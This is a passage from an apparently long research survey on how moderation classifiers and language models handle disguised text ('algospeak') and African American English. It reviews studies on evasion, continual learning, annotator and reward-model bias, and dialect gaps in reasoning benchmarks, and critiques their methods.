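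To test the model, the researchers wrote 20 short English sentences containing false claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o ranked the words in each sentence by how much they influenced its judgment that the sentence was misinformation. A researcher then altered the highest-ranked words by hand, at five levels and with seven methods, such as respelling, abbreviation, emoji and code words, which produced 700 texts. None of the texts came from users, and no people took part as readers. Seven language models filled both roles. In one task they judged whether a text contained misinformation, and in the other they tried to restore the altered words.

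For most combinations of model and method, detection fell as the researchers altered more words. Understanding also tended to fall, but less consistently. Results varied more between methods than between models. GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of the sentences after the researchers had respelled five words in each, probably because substitutions such as "@" for "a" are common. Code words reduced detection far more, and with four in each sentence, 80% of the sentences went undetected.

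But code words also destroyed a text's meaning before they hid it from the detector. In the fitted curves, the models lost the meaning of most texts at 0.5 to 1.2 code words per sentence, but a text needed at least 1.7 to escape detection half the time. The paper gives two values for GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold, 2.7 and 3.7, both far above the 0.85 at which that model lost the meaning of most texts. Respelling preserved the meaning better but rarely escaped detection, so neither method would serve an evader well, judging by these models.

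Real algospeak works better because its readers already know the words. A regular TikTok user has seen "unalive" many times, while a model given an unfamiliar code word has to infer its meaning from a single sentence. This shared knowledge raises $\beta$ in the equation. The protection is temporary, because a code that millions of people understand is likely to appear in the training text of later models.

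Some alterations may also have removed the false claim itself, as with the word-replacing attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues studied, so a model that doesn't flag the sentence may be right. The trade-off between disguise and readability also differs between languages. Native speakers could easily read the Chinese homophones in CNTP, yet the models missed about half of them. Only a study with human readers could show how much disguise a given audience will tolerate.

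### Keeping a detector up to date

A detector that a company trains only once becomes less effective over time because it learns the disguises in its training data, while users keep inventing new ones. A neural network retrained only on new examples tends to lose part of what it learned from the old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining from scratch on all the old and new data avoids this, but takes more computation each round. Continual learning methods update a model step by step while preserving its earlier abilities.

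In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) applied continual learning to detecting disguised abuse in English. They used a program to alter comments from Jigsaw's data in nine ways. Seven changed words or phrases, for example by repeating letters, masking them with asterisks or substituting slang abbreviations. The other two left the comment intact but surrounded it with distracting or authoritative-sounding text. They also altered harmless comments in the same ways, so that a detector could not succeed by flagging everything that looked odd.

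In the first experiment, a BERT classifier trained on one kind of alteration did well on that kind but worse on almost all the others, and on many it did no better than guessing.

ContiGuard updates the same classifier on each of the nine kinds in turn. A large language model first writes a note on what the altered comment might mean and what suggests it is toxic, and the classifier combines this note with the comment. Training then strengthens the internal features that help separate toxic from harmless text and weakens those that point equally to both. The system also keeps a few examples of each earlier kind and trains the updated classifier to represent them much as the previous version did.

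| Detector | Average accuracy on all nine kinds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 62.5% |
| Perspective | 64.7% |
| BERT, trained on each kind in turn | 78.3% |
| BERT, trained on all kinds together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |

ContiGuard scored eight percentage points higher than the classifier given simple sequential training, which is the most informative comparison because both saw the same kinds of alteration in the same order. It even slightly outperformed the classifier trained on all the data together. Most of its advantage comes from the language model's notes. Accuracy fell to 82.0% without them, but only to 84.7% without the stored examples.

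The gap between ContiGuard and the two commercial services is less meaningful, because neither service had been trained on these alterations and Kang and colleagues built the test set from texts that a detector had already misclassified. Perspective's 64.7% therefore does not show how well it performs on ordinary disguised comments.

Kang and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on the collected spellings in NoisyHate, where it beat the best previously published accuracy of 67.2%. It was even more accurate when trained on only 20% to 60% of the generated data instead of all of it. The researchers suggest that real respellings are milder than the generated ones, so further training on extreme cases makes the classifier less suited to real text. The result is encouraging, but it also indicates that generated disguises are an imperfect substitute for collected ones.

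The experiment simplifies how disguises change over time. Its nine kinds of disguise arrive in separate batches, each with 2,584 labelled training examples, whereas a platform must first notice a new code and find out what it means. None of the nine resembles inventing a word like "unalive". The closest is replacing words with slang and abbreviations, on which ContiGuard had its lowest accuracy, 80.6%.

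Faster updates also don't help creators whose harmless videos the system misjudges. Some creators told Steen and colleagues that TikTok had learned what "seggs" meant and begun to restrict videos containing it. A detector that recognizes the code but still doesn't account for context will block sex education again. Training on disguised harmless comments, as Kang and colleagues did, should reduce this risk, but a useful test would need posts by people who use codes to talk about sex, suicide or politics without abusing anyone.

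## African American English and toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers also wrongly flag harmless text in African American English (AAE), where "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective rated the first sentence 95% toxic and the second less than 10%. Classifiers can miss disguised abuse, like that in the ANTHRO tests, which harms the people it targets. Flagging ordinary AAE instead harms the writer, whose harmless post a platform may remove.

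### Features of AAE

Millions of people across the United States speak AAE. Its grammar includes the habitual "be", as in "she be working". Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) give other examples in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. "They walking too fast" leaves out "are", and "He don't want no teacher yelling at him" uses two negative words to express a single negation, as Spanish does.

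Online, writers often spell words as they pronounce them, for example "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about". "Ass" often adds emphasis without insulting anyone. Some speakers also greet friends with a form of a racial slur that Black communities have reclaimed, but it is still offensive when outsiders use it. A classifier whose only input is the text lacks information about who is speaking to whom.

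### How researchers identified AAE on Twitter

Researchers studying AAE online needed a large collection of it, but Twitter profiles rarely state the author's race or dialect. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, used location instead. They took tweets from 2013 with map coordinates and looked up the census block group each one came from, an area of about 600 to 3,000 people. For each author, they averaged the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in those areas. After removing retweets, links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million people.

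Labelling every tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood as AAE would have been too crude, because people write differently from one message to the next. Blodgett and colleagues therefore used a topic model, a program that sorts words into groups according to where they occur together. Their model had four groups, one for each census category. It repeatedly reassigned each word $w$ in message $m$ by author $u$ to a group $k$, with probability

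$$p(z=k) \propto \frac{N_{wk}+\beta/V}{N_k+\beta}\cdot\frac{N_{mk}+\alpha\,\pi_{uk}}{N_m+\alpha}$$

The first fraction is the share of group $k$'s words that are $w$. The second is the share of the message's other words that the model has assigned to group $k$, adjusted towards $\pi_{uk}$, the census share for the author's neighbourhoods. $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, and $\beta$ prevents probabilities of zero. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10, so in a message with ten other words, the census share and those words have equal weight in the second fraction.

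They then collected all tweets from users whose language the model attributed at least 80% to the African American group. This produced 830,000 tweets, and the same method yielded 7.3 million "white-aligned" tweets for comparison. The first corpus contains AAE grammar. Habitual "be" before a verb, as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common there as in the white-aligned tweets, and "done" for a completed action was about nine times as common.

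The census data is still only a rough proxy for dialect. Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all its speakers are African American. People who share their location are an unusual sample of Twitter users, and a neighbourhood's population is weak evidence about any one resident. The "Asian" group in the model mostly collected words from foreign languages, which shows that a group's language can match its census label only loosely. The 80% cut-off also favours authors who use AAE heavily, so the corpus does not represent Black Twitter users in general.

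### From annotators' judgements to classifier errors

Sap and colleagues used this topic model to look for AAE in two datasets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. Thomas Davidson and others published the first, a set of about 25,000 tweets, in 2017. They found the tweets by searching for terms on a list of hate speech, and online workers labelled each tweet "hate speech", "offensive" or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published the second in 2018. It has about 100,000 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

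In both datasets, workers gave harsher labels to tweets that the model scored as more likely to be AAE. The correlation with AAE was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.35 for "abusive" in the Founta data, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Sap and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not seen. For each dialect group $g$, they calculated the false-positive rate, the share of tweets without a given label that the classifier wrongly gave that label:

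$$\text{FPR}_g = P(\text{classified as offensive} \mid \text{not labelled offensive},\ g)$$

| Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly classified as "offensive" (Davidson data) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly classified as "abusive" (Founta data) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly classified as neither hateful nor offensive (Davidson data) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Wrongly classified as "none" (Founta data) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

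The classifiers therefore flagged AAE tweets too often and white-aligned tweets too rarely. But the 46.3% rate would not apply to everyday AAE. More than three-quarters of the Davidson tweets are labelled "offensive", partly because of how the researchers searched for them, so a classifier trained on this data becomes more likely to predict that label.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets outside the two datasets. On Blodgett's tweets, the Davidson classifier gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. On tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The second comparison does not depend on guessing the dialect from location. Its gap is smaller, as one would expect if many Black authors write some or all of their tweets in more standard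 English.

To find out whether the annotators were part of the cause, the researchers asked new workers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. About three-quarters of the workers were white.

| Information shown with AAE tweets | "Yes, this could offend someone" | "Yes, this offends me" |
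|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how offensive workers thought a tweet might be to others. Only the author's likely race significantly reduced how offensive workers found it themselves. The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so their content cannot explain the change. However, the instructions also told workers in the second and third groups that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some workers may have followed this hint, or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

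These results suggest how the bias gets into a classifier. Annotators who are unfamiliar with AAE mark harmless tweets as offensive, and their judgements become the labels in the training data. Training then adjusts the classifier to minimise

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a tweet and $y_i$ its label. This rewards the classifier for reproducing the label, whether or not the label is right. If "ass" appears mostly in tweets labelled "offensive", the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of offence, including in "I saw his ass yesterday".

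Testing against the same labels hides some false positives. If a worker wrongly labeled an AAE tweet offensive and the classifier does too, the test counts the classifier's answer as correct. The true false-positive rate on AAE could therefore be higher than the one in the table.

### Whether grammar or word choice triggers the classifiers

Harris and colleagues tested whether classifiers react to the grammar of AAE or to particular words. They trained two BERT classifiers, one on the Davidson data and one on part of the Founta data, and ran them on 50,000 of Blodgett's tweets that were very likely to be AAE. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass".

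| Classifier's label | All AAE tweets | Tweets with swear words | The same tweets with milder words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (Davidson data) | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| "Abusive" (Founta data) | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| "Hate speech" (Founta data) | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Word choice matters, although many tweets kept their label after the change. Some replacements failed. Of 50 tweets the researchers checked by hand, 78% lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that milder words lead to milder labels. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the replacement words they chose, so the figures in the table are not precise estimates.

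To study grammar, Harris and colleagues searched the tweets for phrases typical of AAE. The Davidson classifier called 27.9% of tweets with phrases such as "he be" offensive, and 28.7% of those with phrases such as "he done", both close to the 28.5% for all the AAE tweets. It called 25.4% of tweets with phrases such as "ain't nobody" offensive, but there were only 138 of these tweets. The researchers concluded that these grammatical features had little effect.

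This is weak evidence that grammar is harmless, because the study compared AAE tweets with other AAE tweets. The search found its phrases in at most 15% of the tweets, and the rest probably contained other features of the dialect. A stronger test, which Harris and colleagues recommend for future work, would change only the grammar of a sentence and compare the two versions.

A check by Sap and colleagues also suggests that vocabulary contributes to the correlations with AAE, but that no single word accounts for most of them. For each word in the vocabulary, they removed all tweets containing it and recalculated the correlations. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta data, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after they removed tweets containing the reclaimed slur.

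### Whether the gap reflects differences in content

AAE and white-aligned tweets come from different people, who may write about different things. If one group swears or argues more often, its average toxicity score will be higher even if dialect itself doesn't affect the classifier's scores. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that part of their analysis assumes that tweets in each dialect are equally toxic on average.

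In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier, on 10,000 AAE and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from Blodgett's data. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the white-aligned ones. Ghimire calls the gap clear evidence of bias, but acknowledges assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which nobody had checked.

The gap between two averages can be divided into two parts. Let $P_A(c)$ and $P_S(c)$ be the shares of AAE and white-aligned tweets with content of type $c$, and let $s_A(c)$ and $s_S(c)$ be the average scores for that content in each dialect. Then

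$$\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_S=\sum_c\bigl[P_A(c)-P_S(c)\bigr]s_S(c)+\sum_c P_A(c)\bigl[s_A(c)-s_S(c)\bigr]$$

The first sum comes from differences in content, and the second from the classifier scoring the same content differently in another dialect. Suppose a classifier gives every tweet with a swear word a toxicity score of 0.8 and every other tweet 0.05. If 30% of the AAE tweets and 13% of the others contain swear words, the average scores are 0.275 and 0.148. The difference is close to the gap Ghimire reported, even though the second sum is zero in this example.

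Such a classifier could still be unfair. If most of the swearing in the AAE tweets is friendly or emphatic, a score of 0.8 is a mistake, and it affects AAE writers more often because they use those words more often. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from average scores but does not settle whether the classifier is fair. To find out, researchers need reliable judgements of which tweets are harmful.

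Harris and colleagues note that the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset covers any text with profanity, whether or not it hurts anyone. Under that definition, a classifier is correct to label "I saw his ass yesterday" offensive. The harm arises if a platform removes the post because of the label.

The experiment with annotators compared judgements of the same tweets, so differences in content can't explain its results. In the tests by Sap and colleagues, the correlation between Perspective's scores and AAE was 0.31 and 0.45 on the two hate speech datasets but only 0.06 on random tweets from Blodgett's data. The hate speech datasets contain many more tweets with strong language, where classifiers and annotators are most likely to misjudge AAE.

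### Language models as moderators

With Perspective about to close, more platforms are using language models that follow a moderation policy written in ordinary language. In principle, such a model could use context to tell a friendly greeting from an insult. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on 300 posts containing three slurs that Black, gay and other communities have reclaimed to varying degrees. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author was also a member.

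The researchers compared these judgements with the output of four general models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems, including OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard 3. None agreed reliably with the community, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. The moderation systems had no consistent advantage over the general models. When the researchers explained in the prompt how reclaimed use differs from derogatory use, the reasons that models gave changed more than their decisions did.

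Reclaimed slurs are a small and difficult part of AAE, so these results do not show how often language models flag ordinary AAE. The scoring was also partly approximate. For example, WildGuard's output indicates only whether a request is harmful, and Chance and Chang counted a "yes" as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. Several of the models date from 2024, and current ones may use context better.

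*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares paired versions of everyday tweets, though it measures sentiment, not toxicity. Its researchers had a Gemini model translate 17,479 of Blodgett's AAE tweets into Standard American English (SAE) and then back into AAE. Six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labelled every version positive, negative or neutral.

Translating the text back into AAE helped separate the effect of dialect from translation errors. The researchers kept only examples in which a model gave both AAE versions the same label and native speakers found the second one natural. The SAE version still received a different label in 13% to 48% of these cases, depending on the model.

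The highest figures, for Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter version, probably exaggerate the effect of dialect. Both models often changed their label even between two AAE versions of a tweet, so some of the disagreement with the SAE version must come from the same instability. The figures for the other four models ranged from 13% to 21%. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it does not show that the models judged AAE more negatively.

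Grammar had a clearer effect in another part of the study, which compared the probabilities that the models gave to AAE and SAE continuations of the same text. All six gave higher probabilities to SAE overall, and the difference was largest in examples with negative constructions such as "ain't nobody". This need not conflict with the findings of Harris and colleagues, because an uncommon construction can make text less predictable to a language model without making a toxicity classifier label it abusive.

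### Dialect bias in reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers by how well they match human preferences. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scores AAE inaccurately, every chatbot trained with it may learn those errors.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model $r$ was correct when it gave the better answer the higher score:

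$$r(x, y_{\text{better}}) > r(x, y_{\text{worse}})$$

A program then translated the prompts and answers into AAE using rules for grammar and pronunciation. All 17 models became less accurate, by four percentage points on average and seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the PIN when the exchange was in SAE, but the order reversed when it was in AAE.

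The models also gave the AAE versions lower scores. Mire and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's $d$, which divides the average difference by the spread of the scores. The gap ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, which is moderate to large. Even when the prompt was in AAE, every model still scored SAE answers higher than AAE answers.

These preferences largely disappeared on human-written text. On 2,365 AAE texts paired with human translations into SAE, six models scored SAE significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. The earlier preferences may therefore partly reflect awkward machine translation. AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of text from the pronunciation rules at only 3.01 out of 5. But the test on human-written text is not decisive either, because the texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models do not normally score.

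The fall in accuracy is the more worrying result, because a chatbot should protect a PIN in any dialect. It is less clear whether a chatbot should reply in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

### Relabelling, retraining and other remedies

Correcting the labels addresses the problem closest to its source. When Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect, the share of AAE tweets that annotators thought could offend someone fell by 9 percentage points. Telling them the author's likely race reduced it by 12. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so they did not measure how much those labels would reduce false positives. Annotators who speak AAE would not need a program to guess the dialect from location. When Harris and colleagues wrote, there was no dataset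 of tweets by Black speakers of AAE with reliable hate speech labels, and they called for one.

Another approach is to add a classifier that specialises in AAE. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) combined one with a general classifier and report that this substantially reduced racial bias with little loss of overall accuracy. Such a system has to recognise AAE, so it can fail writers whose dialect it does not detect. Harris and colleagues also cite evidence that common debiasing techniques, which adjust the training method, reduce bias against AAE less than correcting the training data does.

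Changing the cut-off for removal does not solve the problem. In Ghimire's test, toxic-bert flagged a larger share of AAE tweets than of white-aligned ones at every cut-off except the extremes. A higher cut-off would spare some harmless AAE posts but let more abuse through.

For language models, the 2026 study of sentiment labels tested activation steering, which changes a model's internal values while it runs. The researchers averaged the difference in these values between AAE and SAE versions of the same texts, then added a multiple of that average at four layers. This raised the share of pairs with matching sentiment labels by 4 to 14 percentage points, while a light form of retraining raised it by at most 5. The best model still gave different labels to the two versions in 14% of pairs. Nobody seems to have tried the method on toxicity.

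Correcting spelling helps with typos, but AAE contains no error to correct. Translating it into SAE before classification can lose the writer's tone and meaning, and the classifier still makes the same mistake on any AAE text the system fails to translate.

Simply making a classifier more lenient towards AAE would leave some people less protected from abuse. Black women, disabled people and LGBTQ+ people also face harassment from within Black communities, as Harris and colleagues point out, and some of that abuse is in AAE. A test of any remedy therefore has to include both abusive and harmless AAE, and measure how much of the abuse the classifier still catches.

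## Dialect in questions put to large language models

A chatbot that misinterprets a question in AAE can give a wrong answer with no sign that the wording was the cause. Researchers measure how often this happens by putting the same questions to a model in AAE and SAE and comparing the answers. Published gaps range from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points, partly because researchers obtain the AAE text in different ways.

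### Rules, rewriting and recorded speech

The cheapest method is to convert SAE text with grammatical rules. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents a program with 189 rules that covers 50 varieties of English. The rules come from an atlas in which linguists recorded each variety's features and how common they are. The program extends VALUE, an earlier tool with 11 rules for AAE.

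Multi-VALUE identifies the parts of speech in a sentence and the grammatical links between its words, then uses rules to change matching structures. One rule removes a verb ending, as in "He speak English", and another produces "It's some food in the fridge" from "There's some food in the fridge". The program always applies a rule if the feature it produces is obligatory in the chosen dialect, but only 30% of the time if the feature is rare.

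Speakers of ten varieties judged the output of 92 rules, and 74 of those rules gave acceptable text more than 95% of the time. However, only one of the 72 speakers spoke urban AAE. Small errors also add up when several rules change the same sentence. Converting questions into Indian English took many changes, and only 66.1% of the converted questions were free of mistakes.

Researchers can instead ask speakers to rewrite questions in their own dialect. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* to create ReDial, a set of 1,216 questions in both varieties. Speakers use vocabulary and phrasing that the rules miss. But because they know they are producing examples of AAE, they may use more of its features than they would in an everyday question.

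Recorded conversation avoids that problem. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) contains more than 220 interviews with AAE speakers born between 1888 and 2005, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026).

| Source of the AAE text | Who chose the wording | SAE version for a paired test | Main weakness |
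|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (VALUE, Multi-VALUE) | Software | Yes | Keeps SAE vocabulary and phrasing |
| Rewriting (ReDial) | Speakers, on request | Yes | May exaggerate the dialect |
| Conversation (CORAAL) | Speakers, in interviews | No | Speech, with no correct answers to score |

### ReDial's rewritten questions

Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote questions from seven existing tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Those who worked on the programming questions had a background in computer science. The writers could add fillers and change the phrasing but could not change numbers, units, names or code. Another AAE speaker checked that each question sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that it still contained the necessary information. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check the questions and reviewed by hand any that it flagged.

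The table shows one mathematics problem, split into parts for comparison.

| SAE | AAE |
|---|---|
| John is raising money for a school trip. | John been raisin' money fo' a school trip. |
| He has applied for help from the school, | He done ask the school fo' help, |
| which has decided to cover half the cost of the trip. | and they decided they gon' be coverin' half the trip cost. |
| How much money is John missing if he has \$50 and the trip costs \$300? | How much money John be missin' if he got \$50, and the trip cost \$300. |

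The answer to both is \$100. "Gon'" means "going to".

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models between September and December 2024. The average score fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE, a drop of 6.8 percentage points, or 11% of the SAE score. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. The last column of the table gives the gap when the prompt included an instruction to think step by step.

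| Model | SAE | AAE | Gap in points | Gap with step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering, had one of the smallest gaps. Most of that gap came from logic questions, where its score fell from 87.8% to 81.5%. (The paper's summary table appears to swap the logic and mathematics labels, but its detailed results show which is which.) Today's leading models also reason before answering, so they may have small gaps too, but ReDial's published results do not cover them.

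The planning questions list the steps of a task, how long each takes and which must come first, then ask for the shortest time in which the task can be finished. GPT-4o's score on them fell from 78.3% in SAE to 31.2% in AAE, which accounts for about 80% of its overall gap between the two dialects. When instructed to work step by step, it scored 76.2% in SAE and 66.2% in AAE. GPT-4o could therefore solve most of the AAE questions, but often failed to work through them unless told to.

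The writers rephrased the instructions as well as the questions, which may have changed how models approached a task. For example, "Encode the final answer" became "wrap that answer up". In one programming question, GPT-4o mistook an AAE instruction about what to name a function for a general remark. A correct program can fail an automatic test if its function has the wrong name. Changes in the instructions might also help explain why Llama-3.1-70B solved 68.0% of one set of mathematics problems in SAE but 92.0% in AAE.

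Some rewritten questions may also contain mistakes. The AAE version of a question about apple pies, as Lin and colleagues quote it, states both that a man sold 4 fewer boxes on Saturday than on Sunday and that he sold 15 more on Sunday than on Saturday, which cannot both be true. They describe GPT-4o's confusion over this question as a failure of reasoning. The instructions for the school-trip problem misspell "then" as "tehn". Such mistakes may be rare, but they mean that the gap reflects everything the writers changed, not only dialect.

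### Comparing AAE with misspelled text

AAE might be difficult for models only because it looks unusual to them. To test this, Lin and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced characters and words in the SAE questions until they were at least as unpredictable to a model as the AAE versions. They measured this with perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

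Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token $t_i$, given the tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A higher value means less predictable text. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average was 9.4 for the SAE questions and 17.5 for the AAE ones.

At similar perplexity, Llama-3.1-70B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-Medium did worse on AAE than on misspelled SAE, so unfamiliar text does not fully explain the gap, at least for these two models. But the two sets still differed in what had been changed. Random errors often fall on words that do not affect the answer, while the AAE writers had rephrased conditions and instructions on which the answer depended.

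Lin and colleagues also converted the SAE questions with Multi-VALUE's rules. Scores generally fell further as Multi-VALUE added more AAE features, but for every model except Phi-3-Mini, even the highest setting lowered scores less than human rewriting did. Grammar therefore seems to cause part of the gap, and phrasing, tone or mistakes in the human rewriting seem to cause the rest. Tests that rely on rules alone may underestimate how much AAE affects a model.

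### Exam questions converted by a language model

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write the AAE text. The prompt explained VALUE's 11 grammatical features with examples and left out spellings that imitate pronunciation. AAE speakers rated the realism of the converted sentences at 7.97 out of 10.

The researchers made dialect versions of 1,333 logic questions and 2,850 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several small open models, on both the dialect and the Standard American English versions. They report that accuracy on the dialect versions was lower by an average of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities, relative to the Standard American English scores.

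| Subject | Average in SAE | Average in AAE | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 64.4% | 57.1% | 7.3 | 11% |
| Social science | 70.5% | 59.4% | 11.0 | 16% |
| Humanities | 65.7% | 55.4% | 10.3 | 16% |
| Logic | 47.0% | 43.2% | 3.8 | 8% |

The table averages the scores that Zhou and colleagues published for each model. These averages give a relative drop of about 16% for the humanities, so the 18.2% figure appears to be a mistake. Conversion errors may also explain some of the gap. As a check, the researchers converted questions back into SAE and found 93.7% "semantic equivalence". If this means that about 6% of the questions had changed meaning, the errors could account for up to about six points of the gap.

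Zhou and colleagues also measured how easy the models' explanations were to read, using the Flesch Reading Ease Score:

$$\text{FRES} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A higher score means shorter sentences and words. Explanations scored 4.6 to 11.2 points higher when the question was in AAE. For example, GPT-4's average rose from 40.5 to 48.5, though both scores are in the range the researchers describe as college level. The explanations for AAE questions also contained more tentative words.

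A simpler explanation can be more useful, and the formula does not measure whether a model has left out anything important. Some of the explanations were also for different answers, because the models answered fewer AAE questions correctly. The result is still a concern for teaching, since two students who ask the same question could receive explanations at different levels because of their dialect.

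Zhou and colleagues narrowed the dialect gap without rewriting the questions by combining several prompts, including instructions to answer as an expert teacher and to recognise the dialect. GPT-4's score on African American English questions rose from 71.8% to 78.8%, and the gap shrank from 10.7 to 4.8 points.

### Which grammatical features matter

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, converted questions with Multi-VALUE's rules and left the answer options in SAE. They tested three models on MMLU, on a set of science questions, and on BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions from Google users. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

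| Model | BoolQ, all altered questions | MMLU, all altered questions | MMLU, only questions answered correctly in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | −3.6 | +0.1 | −15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.8 | −1.8 | −7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.9 | −2.3 | −7.7 |

The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 20%, a figure that comes from counting only questions the model had answered correctly in SAE. Like an attack success rate, this measure includes answers that change from right to wrong but ignores those that change from wrong to right. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy in SAE, $b$ the share of its right answers that become wrong, and $c$ the share of its wrong answers that become right. The overall change in accuracy is

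$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,b$$

For Gemma-2B on MMLU, $a$ is about 0.34 and $b$ about 0.16, so about 5% of all answers changed from right to wrong. The overall score hardly changed, so about as many answers changed from wrong to right. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so many of Gemma-2B's right answers were probably lucky guesses.

Zhou and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B on MMLU and found drops of 4 to 6 points, depending on the subject, compared with 1.8 points here. The two teams converted the text differently, which probably explains part of the gap. They also prompted the model differently and used different selections of questions.

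Pan and colleagues then applied the rules one at a time. Moving a phrase to the front of a sentence lowered accuracy in all three models, while leaving out "the" rarely did. Using "it" in place of "there", leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun phrase, and using "y'all" were especially damaging. On questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE and that one of these rules could change, that rule alone caused at least 45% of the accuracy loss from all the dialect's rules together. In the American varieties, including AAE, the share was 64% to 85%.

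Nine of the 20 rules that significantly reduced accuracy occur in more than one dialect. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on a few grammatical structures could therefore help speakers of several dialects, but they did not test this. Such training would also not cover differences in phrasing like those in ReDial.

Training on many varieties of English has had mixed results. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on VALUE's AAE version of it. The models scored 10 to 12 points lower on the AAE version. The researchers then trained them on text from 18 varieties of English, followed by ordinary training in following instructions. The gap disappeared for Qwen3-8B, partly because its score on the standard version fell by 4 points. It shrank to between 5 and 7 points for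 the other two models.

### Recognising AAE and continuing in it

De Timmerman and colleagues used CORAAL to test whether models recognise AAE grammar in conversation and whether they use it themselves. People may speak more formally to a stranger, so the researchers chose interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well. They sampled 100 six-turn segments and showed the models only the first five turns of each.

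The first task was to detect five features: habitual "be", a missing form of "be", a missing "-s" on a verb, "is" or "was" with a plural subject, and multiple negation. A linguist had marked these features by hand. The researchers scored each feature with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of a model's detections that are right, and recall $R$, the share of real cases it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

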